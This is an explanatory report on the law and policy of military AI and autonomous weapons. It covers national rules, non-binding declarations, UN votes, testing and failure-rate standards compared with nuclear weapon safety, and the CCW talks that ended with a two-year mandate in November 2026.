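American statutes deal more with reporting than with control. Since late 2023 the Pentagon has had to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The same act makes it US policy to keep human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Neither these provisions nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each attack by a conventional autonomous weapon. The directive leaves the Pentagon to decide how much human judgement is appropriate.

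In 2023, members of Congress from both parties proposed a firmer nuclear rule, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The Senate committee's plan for the new drone command, which Congress was still debating in early December 2026, covers who tests autonomous weapons but does not limit what the weapons may do.

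China's AI rules mostly cover civilian services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer the technology to the public. The Data Security Law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. The closest China has come to a public rule on AI weapons is a position paper it submitted to the UN's weapons talks in December 2021, in which it asked states to keep relevant weapons under human control. The paper is a diplomatic statement, and Chinese courts could not enforce it against military commanders.

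Russian technology companies signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021 that covers only civilian uses. In 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which Russia has described to other governments. In that document, the ministry accepts that international humanitarian law applies and that people remain responsible, but the concept is a policy, not a statute.

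### The Political Declaration and the summits

Governments have made several promises about military AI that are not legally binding. The most detailed is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will take steps such as legal reviews, give senior officials oversight of high-consequence uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before opening the text to other governments in November 2023.

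By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, including the United States but not China or Russia. The endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States does not appear to have formally renounced the Declaration. It did not need to, because the Declaration has no reporting requirement that a government could be seen to miss.

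The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, or REAIM. Each summit produced a non-binding document.

| Promise | What it asks for | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, Call to Action (2023) | National strategies and further discussion | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Reviews, oversight, testing and the ability to switch off | 58 | Yes; process stopped in 2025 | No | No |
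| Seoul, Blueprint for Action (2024) | 20 actions, including human involvement in nuclear decisions | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, Pathways to Action (2026) | 20 principles on responsibility, testing and training | 45 | No | No | No |

Just Security reports that China objected in Seoul mainly to the wording on nuclear weapons. Xi accepted a similar sentence with President Biden two months later, so China did not oppose the idea in every setting.

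Support fell sharply at the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed on the second day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also agree to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal.

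Some states would not accept even this. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the choice of whether to accept limits a "prisoner's dilemma". *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (Harjani and Liu, 2026) reports that the text includes only two of the five main recommendations of the expert commission that advised the process. The text leaves out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts.

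It is unclear whether Spain invited Russia. Just Security mentioned Russia's absence before the meeting began but did not explain it. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists Russia among the states that refused to sign. Both accounts may be right, since a government can decline to endorse a text without attending. Because Russia may not have been invited, its missing signature is weaker evidence of its views than its votes at the United Nations.

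### General Assembly resolutions

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are recommendations, so voting for one creates no legal duty. But every member state can vote, so the results show where governments stand. The 2025 figures below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does.

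| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (First Committee, 2023) | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons (Assembly, December 2025) | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI (Assembly, December 2025) | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command (Assembly, December 2025) | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against |

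The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have been modest. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report on governments' views. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to create a new forum for discussion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The 2025 text urged the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments discuss these weapons, to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee went further and called for negotiations on an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

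The broader resolution on military AI restricted no weapons and only arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) links its later opposition to Trump's call for American victory in an AI race. The US delegation said the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". It also called any attempt to settle AI's future at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

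Mexico's resolution on nuclear command was more demanding. Its text, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those with AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Harjani and Liu suggest that these states reject outside conditions on how they use their arsenals. Several have accepted human control in other documents, so their votes are not good evidence that they want software to launch missiles.

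Repeated resolutions can contribute to customary law if they show that states regard a rule as binding. Opposition from the states that own the weapons makes this harder. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered many Assembly resolutions against nuclear weapons. It found that they did not show that states accepted the weapons were illegal, because so many states had voted against them or abstained. Lawyers would face the same problem if they cited the 2025 vote as evidence of a customary rule on nuclear command systems.

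### Is existing law enough?

Governments disagree over whether IHL is adequate or new binding rules are needed, according to another A News report. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules at the CCW's review conference in November. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts all others.

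The strike on the school in Minab supports the view that existing law is enough. If officers relied on outdated images without checking for newer ones, they probably broke the duty to verify targets. It makes no legal difference whether the faulty target information came from an analyst or an algorithm. The United States would be responsible for an unlawful strike by its forces, regardless of the software they used. General rules also have the advantage of not going out of date when engineers replace one kind of model with another.

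The argument is weaker when nobody knows the target in advance. Instead of striking the warehouse, the officer might send a drone to search 100 square kilometres for missile trucks for six hours. A News notes that the person using such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. The officer can still judge the likely harm in an empty desert, but in a town it depends on where a truck stops and who is walking past. IHL would forbid the launch if the officer could not limit the effects, but it doesn't define an acceptable area, duration or error rate. Careful lawyers in Washington, Beijing and Moscow could reach different answers without ever knowing it, because their reviews are secret.

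Critics also say nobody may be answerable for a machine's mistake. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An officer who relied on a well-tested system may have had neither, and the engineer who made the fatal error may have left the company years earlier. *General Artificial Intelligence and the US–PRC Arms Race* (Khalymon and Tyshchuk, 2026) identifies legal gaps in attribution and accountability, and a lack of enforceable verification.

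But much of the accountability gap is older than AI. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members and prosecuted none, because investigators concluded that the crew had not known it was a hospital. AI can make such cases harder by dividing one decision among officers, data managers and contractors. In an early example, Palantir replied after Minab that it was not responsible for the underlying data. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not close this gap for decision-support platforms like Maven.

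Predictability is therefore a stronger reason for new rules than accountability. States have added a specific rule to general law before. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons, although IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. With the ban, soldiers and manufacturers could know exactly which weapon was prohibited, and each government no longer had to decide for itself whether the general rule covered it.

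Enforcement would remain a problem under existing or new rules. The United States, China and Russia do not belong to the International Criminal Court, and none accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In most cases, their own commanders and courts decide whether to punish anyone. Hegseth, who runs the department that would have to investigate unlawful attacks by American troops, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025. A Russian diplomat told a UN meeting in 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Neither remark changes the law, and American troops can still face trial under military law for unlawful attacks.

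## What technical standards must military AI meet?

A technical standard is a stated, testable requirement, such as a maximum failure rate under defined conditions. International humanitarian law sets no such rate for AI, so any technical standard has to come from armed forces or their alliances. The United States and Britain have written policies on testing military AI, but the main American policy on autonomous weapons sets no maximum failure rate, and neither country's policies bind other states.

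### What a usable standard would specify

"The drone must be reliable" is an untestable requirement because two honest testers could watch the same flights and disagree about whether the drone passed. The table gives a testable version, invented for a drone that searches for missile trucks by itself, and compares it with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

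| Part of the standard | Invented example | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find and attack one model of missile truck | AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Conditions | Farmland, daylight, no snow, jamming up to a stated strength | Realistic conditions, including an enemy that adapts |
| Failure rate | Attacks at most one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it sees | "Acceptable levels", with no figure |
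| Confidence | 95 percent | "Sufficient confidence", with no figure |
| Human interface | Operator sees the chosen target and has five seconds to cancel | Trained operators can understand it, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| Records | A log of every object the drone considered, with the software version | Data collection after the first operational tests; technology that staff can audit |
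| Retesting | A full repeat after any change to the vision model | Tests after changes, to check that critical safety features still work |

The directive is fairly specific about the interface and retesting, but vaguest about numerical standards. It makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but sets none itself.

The Pentagon also changed its wording on testing in 2023. The previous version required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the new one requires it to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will, which Scharre (2023) called a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, since no finite number of tests can guarantee that a weapon will always work as intended. But the Pentagon did not put a number on sufficient confidence, though statistical methods would have allowed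 it to.

A failure rate also needs a unit, such as mistakes per vehicle or per mission. If a drone mistakenly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees, and it sees 500 on each mission, it would attack at least one on about 39 percent of its missions, assuming its errors are independent.

### Who approves a weapon, and who can make exceptions

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before units receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. This waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing, but Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive that section too.

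The directive binds only the Department of Defense. As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. It also excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover decision-support software such as Maven.

President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive also requires an annual review, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Pentagon could use those reviews to add numerical standards or to loosen the existing tests. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April, the Pentagon expects AI to initiate actions while people monitor it. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official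 responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Britain's main military AI policy is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It requires military AI to follow principles such as human centricity, responsibility and reliability, and gives guidance on safety and assurance, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*). The summary mentions no numerical limits. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, so outsiders can't see how officials decide that a risk is acceptable. Each major British defence organisation now has a senior officer who oversees compliance, according to UK Defence Journal. *AI Assurance in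 UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the difficulties of putting the policy into practice.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use. Its reliability principle resembles the Pentagon's, and neither sets a numerical threshold. By contrast, NATO's safety standard for fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze will arm or fire before its arming sequence begins. But each ally decides whether to adopt a NATO standard, and countries outside the alliance have no duty to follow one.

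China's military standards are called GJB, and Russia's are called GOST RV. Both countries keep many of them secret, so a lack of published limits for autonomous weapons would not show that none exist. These standards do not bind the United States, and no American, British or NATO standard binds China or Russia.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the Pentagon did adopt a limit of one wrong attack per 1,000 opportunities. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can find the *p* at which *n* trials would all succeed only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

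After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were higher than one in 1,000, testers would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

| Rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean trials at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
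| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 410 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 410,000 years |

Thirty flawless demonstrations rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. The totals in the table cover just one set of conditions. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 separately for farmland, desert and towns, by day and by night, testers would need 18,000 trials without a failure, or about two and a half years at 20 a day. The Pentagon's testing office would have less capacity to check such a programme after its 2025 cuts. A rival government would probably have to take the results on trust.

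The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 flights all use the same ten trucks on the same range, they reveal much less about other trucks than about those ten. Computers can simulate 3 million flights fairly cheaply, but if the simulated trucks are never muddy or half hidden under a net, the simulations won't show how the drone handles real trucks in those conditions.

### How nuclear engineers support one in a billion

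The Pentagon has set much stricter numerical limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Two months later Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, issued standards for the "probability of a premature nuclear detonation". In normal storage and operation, it may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a burning aircraft, it may not exceed one in a million per accident.

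Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar, gives the same two figures for modern American weapons in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* Under a Department of Defense safety manual, the Pentagon sets quantitative criteria for each type of weapon, and the Department of Energy implements them. The criteria also cover "one-point safety", which means that if the conventional explosive in a warhead goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT may not exceed one in a million.

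Walske's limits also settled whether a limit of one in a million applied to each year or to a weapon's whole life, which officials had previously been unclear about. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of detonating by accident every year, the chance of at least one accidental detonation would be about 3 percent a year. If the same limit covered a 30-year life, the chance would be about 0.1 percent a year.

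Engineers support these figures mainly by analysing the hydrogen bomb's design, since nobody has run 3 billion trials on one. The parts that cause a detonation sit behind barriers that keep out stray electricity. Power can reach them only when two switches, called strong links, are both closed. One closes only after an operator enters a specific code, and the other only when sensors detect the motion of a normal flight. The weapon also has a weak link, a part it needs to detonate, which is designed to fail in a fire before the strong links do.

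If each strong link fails in at most one accident in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both will fail in at most one accident in a million. Engineers can test a single link thousands of times, and they understand the physics of how it fails. But the calculation depends heavily on the links failing independently. If one accident in 100,000 defeated both links at once, the weapon's failure rate would be at least ten times the limit.

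Older weapons without these features did not meet the limits, but they stayed in service for more than two decades after Walske's letter. The limits also apply only to accidental detonation, so they would not stop a leader from ordering a launch because of a false alarm.

### Why learned software is harder to test

A vision model consists of millions of numbers that the software adjusted while learning from images, and it has no strong link that engineers can take out and test. Engineers can't reliably work out from those numbers which civilian lorries the model will mistake for missile trucks. They therefore depend much more on trials, and trials of learned software are weaker evidence than the table suggests.

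A system's error rate can rise after testing if conditions change. Suppose a drone makes one mistake per 1,000 vehicles in clear weather and one per 20 in snow. If testers hold 1 percent of their trials in snow, they should find about 1.5 mistakes per 1,000. If the army then uses the drone with the same software in a winter campaign where it snows half the time, the rate rises to about 26 per 1,000.

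An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the drone fails. The formula treats failures as chance events, but an opponent who finds a disguise that works can use it every time. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a Pentagon research project whose engineers spent six days training a robot to detect Marines walking around it. The next day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. More trials with Marines who walked normally would not have revealed the problem.

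Software updates can make test results out of date. If a maker retrains the vision model every month, the version that enters a five-month trial will have been replaced before the trial ends. The directive requires weapons to be quick to reprogram, which helps engineers fix mistakes but also creates new versions that need testing. Testers can run thousands of recorded scenes through each version in minutes. This catches many new faults, but only in situations that someone has already recorded. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow.

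As with legal reviews, officials have to decide when an update is large enough to need a new test. Under Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons, the services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov. They must also use test results that another service has already accepted. These rules make sense for an unchanged radar, but officials may not know whether retraining a model creates a new risk until they test it.

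Good records at least show which test results apply to which version. MeriTalk reports that since September, Pentagon software teams that use AI have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software.

### Should there be a fixed number?

A single limit on error rates for all autonomous weapons would be a bad idea. A ship's crew under missile attack may reasonably accept a gun that sometimes fires at a harmless object, because holding fire could lose the ship. The same error rate would be unacceptable over a town. Suppliers might also tune their software to meet the limit in tests without making it much better in combat. A strict limit could also exclude a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, whose error rates armed forces rarely measure.

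The directive cites MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general safety standard, which treats the failure probability of a single software function as difficult to determine. Instead of relying on that probability, the standard requires more thorough analysis and testing for software that has more control over dangerous hardware.

These are good arguments against a single numerical standard for every task, but they don't rule out numerical standards for narrow tasks. For example, testers can list most of the conditions that a gun will face if it may fire only at fast objects approaching a ship over open water. Some parts of an autonomous weapon, such as a boundary the drone may not cross, a timer that ends its search and a command that cancels an attack, can also run on ordinary code without machine learning. Engineers can analyse and test that code much as they would a strong link.

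Separate checks could also reduce mistaken attacks. If a vision model wrongly selects one civilian vehicle in 100, and a second check misses one in 100 of those mistakes, the drone attacks one civilian vehicle in 10,000. To achieve this, the second check has to use different information, such as a radar measurement of the vehicle's shape. Another vision model trained on the same images would probably share many of the first one's errors. Similarly, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was a poor second check because it relied on information from the system it was supposed to check.

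Boundaries and timers limit where and for how long a drone can make mistakes, but they don't help it identify whether a truck inside the boundary is civilian. For a drone that searches a crowded town, testers may find that no affordable set of trials can demonstrate an acceptable error rate. The armed forces would then have to give the drone a narrower task or field it without that evidence.

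## Why is there no treaty on autonomous weapons?

More than 100 states want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have discussed one since 2014 in a forum that decides by consensus, where the United States and Russia have not agreed to negotiate binding rules. In November 2026 the forum's members agreed only to work for two more years on an "instrument", and did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

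States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of its rules are in protocols, which are annexes on particular kinds of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to accept. Supporters of binding law want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

### From "possible measures" to an "instrument"

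According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, governments held informal expert meetings at the CCW from 2014 to 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Its members represent their governments, and any CCW party can block its reports. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles.

The group's mandates have moved slowly towards a treaty. In December 2021 the CCW's review conference asked it to elaborate "possible measures", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the parties asked in 2023 for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let governments work on the contents of a text while they still disagreed about whether it should be binding. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch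 of the Netherlands, wrote a draft, which delegations called the rolling text and revised over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

Support for negotiations grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 CCW parties. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still thought the group might fail to agree even on the elements, but it reached agreement on 4 September 2026, after the chair stopped the clock on the final afternoon and called the delegates back for the evening.

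### What the experts agreed

The GGE's report defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

A few hours before the group adopted the report, the chair said he read the definition as depending on what a system "is capable of", according to a United Nations transcript. The group had rejected versions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. Under this reading, a drone that can find and attack trucks by itself would count even if its maker designed it mainly for manual control. This avoids arguments about which software setting a soldier was using, but it also covers many drones, and an update could bring another one under the definition.

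The chair also explained how a person's choice of target affects whether a system meets the definition. A system that can attack only targets an officer has picked out, such as a particular column of trucks, appears to fall outside it. A system falls within the definition if the officer specifies only "missile trucks" and the system decides which ones to hit. Colombia and Ireland later cited the chair's reading with approval, but a government that disliked this reading could argue that it had agreed only to the text.

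The report treats control and human judgment as necessary for complying with the law that applies in armed conflict. An earlier draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Austria and Belgium preferred the stronger word "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Since September, delegations have used the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. Italy said that people may exercise control and judgment directly or indirectly. Türkiye recorded its understanding that nobody has to control a weapon directly at every phase of its use. On that reading, an officer might control a drone just by setting its search area and time limit before launch.

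The prohibitions add little, because they cover systems that cannot comply with IHL, and existing law already bars armed forces from using those. The report also affirms that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine, and it asks states to reduce bias in autonomous weapons and ensure that users can understand the weapons' likely effects.

### What disappeared from the draft

The table compares the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) with descriptions of the adopted report by Human Rights Watch (2026), the Red Cross and the delegations.

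| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | No such prohibition |
| Production and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL | Removed |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
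| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Changes the system makes | No significant change to its mission without human intervention | Removed |
| Changes engineers make | A new review if they significantly affect targeting | Removed |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
| Accountability | Stays with people | Stays with people |

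The chair cut the paragraph on production and transfer. He explained on 3 September that delegations could not agree on a verb, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some rejected "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" might have made an existing duty look optional. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not delay the report over it.

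Negotiators removed other passages on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The article relays a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The public record is consistent with removals on the last day. Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters that afternoon, and the next week Norway listed human authorisation of changes to those parameters among the measures dropped from the text.

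The Post reported that the two delegations removed a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack, but the December draft contains no such requirement. It calls only for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly of the effects of the targeting functions. A weapon that needed a person's approval for every target would not be autonomous under the group's definition. If the clause existed, it probably came from a 2026 draft and may have covered types of target rather than individual targets.

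Brazil complained that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been removed, saying that all the earlier versions had included them. But none of these words appears in the December draft. Ireland traced them to the chair's version of 5 June 2026, so they may have been in the text for only three months.

Austria objected that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the absence of guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice and of the passage on ethics. Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central and wanted them reconsidered in the next phase. France, without blaming anyone, listed more technical issues as unfinished work for experts: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, testing details, and accountability in practice.

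A rule deleted from the report still applies wherever else it is law. Additional Protocol I, which binds China and Russia, already forbids attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires, and Panama stated for the record that the report cannot weaken such duties. Deleting the rules on modified software and on changes that a weapon makes to its own mission matters more, because existing law covers these subjects much less.

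### What each side argues

Governments defended their positions the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains a transcript.

Russia said it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that international law already applies in full, and that a preventive ban could block autonomous weapons that might harm civilians less than the weapons they replace. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with international humanitarian law but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. This position has some merit, because a gun defending a ship and a drone searching a town need different kinds of supervision. But Russia offered no evidence that its own systems reduce harm. If every state defines control for itself,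 Russia could say that its V2U drone is under human control because a soldier chose where to launch it.

The American case is more about law and time. On 3 September the US delegation said that the text must state legal rules correctly and make clear where it goes beyond the law. It added that states belong to different treaties. This matters because the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and a careless sentence could appear to impose its rules. A week later the delegation said that experts still had to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review a modified weapon. It asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily describe their own practice, which could build confidence before anyone agrees on limits.

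Supporters of a treaty can answer that the CCW has been discussing these weapons for more than a decade. The United States also said the review of modified weapons needed more time, although the December draft already had a workable sentence on it.

In its statement, China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and wanted a mandate that all parties could accept. This leaves open whether the rules should be binding, and their effect would also depend on which weapons they covered. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, any weapon with an off switch falls outside the category. Few armies would want a weapon they cannot stop, so China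 could accept such a ban while giving up almost nothing. The best argument for a narrow ban is that the major powers might all join it, and China's paper also proposes that states regulate the weapons it considers acceptable. China joined the consensus on the much broader definition in September, but that definition only establishes which weapons the text covers and does not ban them.

Austria made the strongest legal argument for a treaty when it said that without one, a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law that everybody claims to accept. New Zealand wants common obligations and standards. The ICRC (2026) seeks bans on some autonomous weapons and would limit all others to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a farmhouse becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, and software would have to recognise that use. At the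 September meeting, the ICRC's delegate said repeatedly that the group's mandate was finished and that the only sensible next step was to negotiate.

Singapore shares the hope for binding rules but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed outside it. Norway, which wants a binding instrument, suggested combining prohibitions with regulations and practical guidelines, and Switzerland was open to something similar. Panama doubted the value of another round of talks and proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days if the conference merely renewed the old mandate.

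### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to act. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, Russia objected at the opening to the European Union and civil society groups participating as observers, so delegations had to continue in informal sessions.

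Russia had given notice of this in September, when it argued that the rules gave such observers no automatic right to speak and that some had used earlier meetings to make political accusations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) records that Russia let them take part in the preparatory meeting on condition that this set no precedent. A state can reasonably want a weapons meeting to stick to weapons, but when Russia raised the matter again in November, with only five days available, the dispute used up time that supporters of a negotiating mandate needed.

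On Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly demanded changes to the draft final report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. By mid-afternoon on Friday, the last scheduled day, the parties were still deadlocked.

They also disagreed about how long the work should take. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. The United States proposed five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. France sought support for a text with both binding and non-binding parts. Egypt protested that the talks had excluded several countries that are not parties to the CCW.

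The conference reached agreement early on Saturday 21 November. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties therefore asked the GGE to "elaborate" (in some reports, "develop") an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

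Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from its usual work of reviewing how states carry out the convention.

The new verb, "elaborate", does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, in a resolution sponsored by Russia, assigned a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted that convention five years later. But the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument, not a convention, so campaigners are right that it contains no commitment to binding law. It still goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, in which the parties asked only for elements of an instrument.

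### Where the press accounts disagree

Headlines about a collapse in Geneva described Friday's deadlock, but the conference adopted a mandate a few hours later. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled and acted in bad faith while the US delegation looked for a consensus statement. Swiss public radio and television reported that both countries opposed a binding agreement. Both accounts can be true, because the first concerns how the two countries negotiated and the second concerns what they wanted. In September the Americans had asked for a process of several years within the CCW, and in November they got one, though shorter than they wanted. Russia had also said it wanted a new mandate, so its delays may have been a way to get a weaker one.

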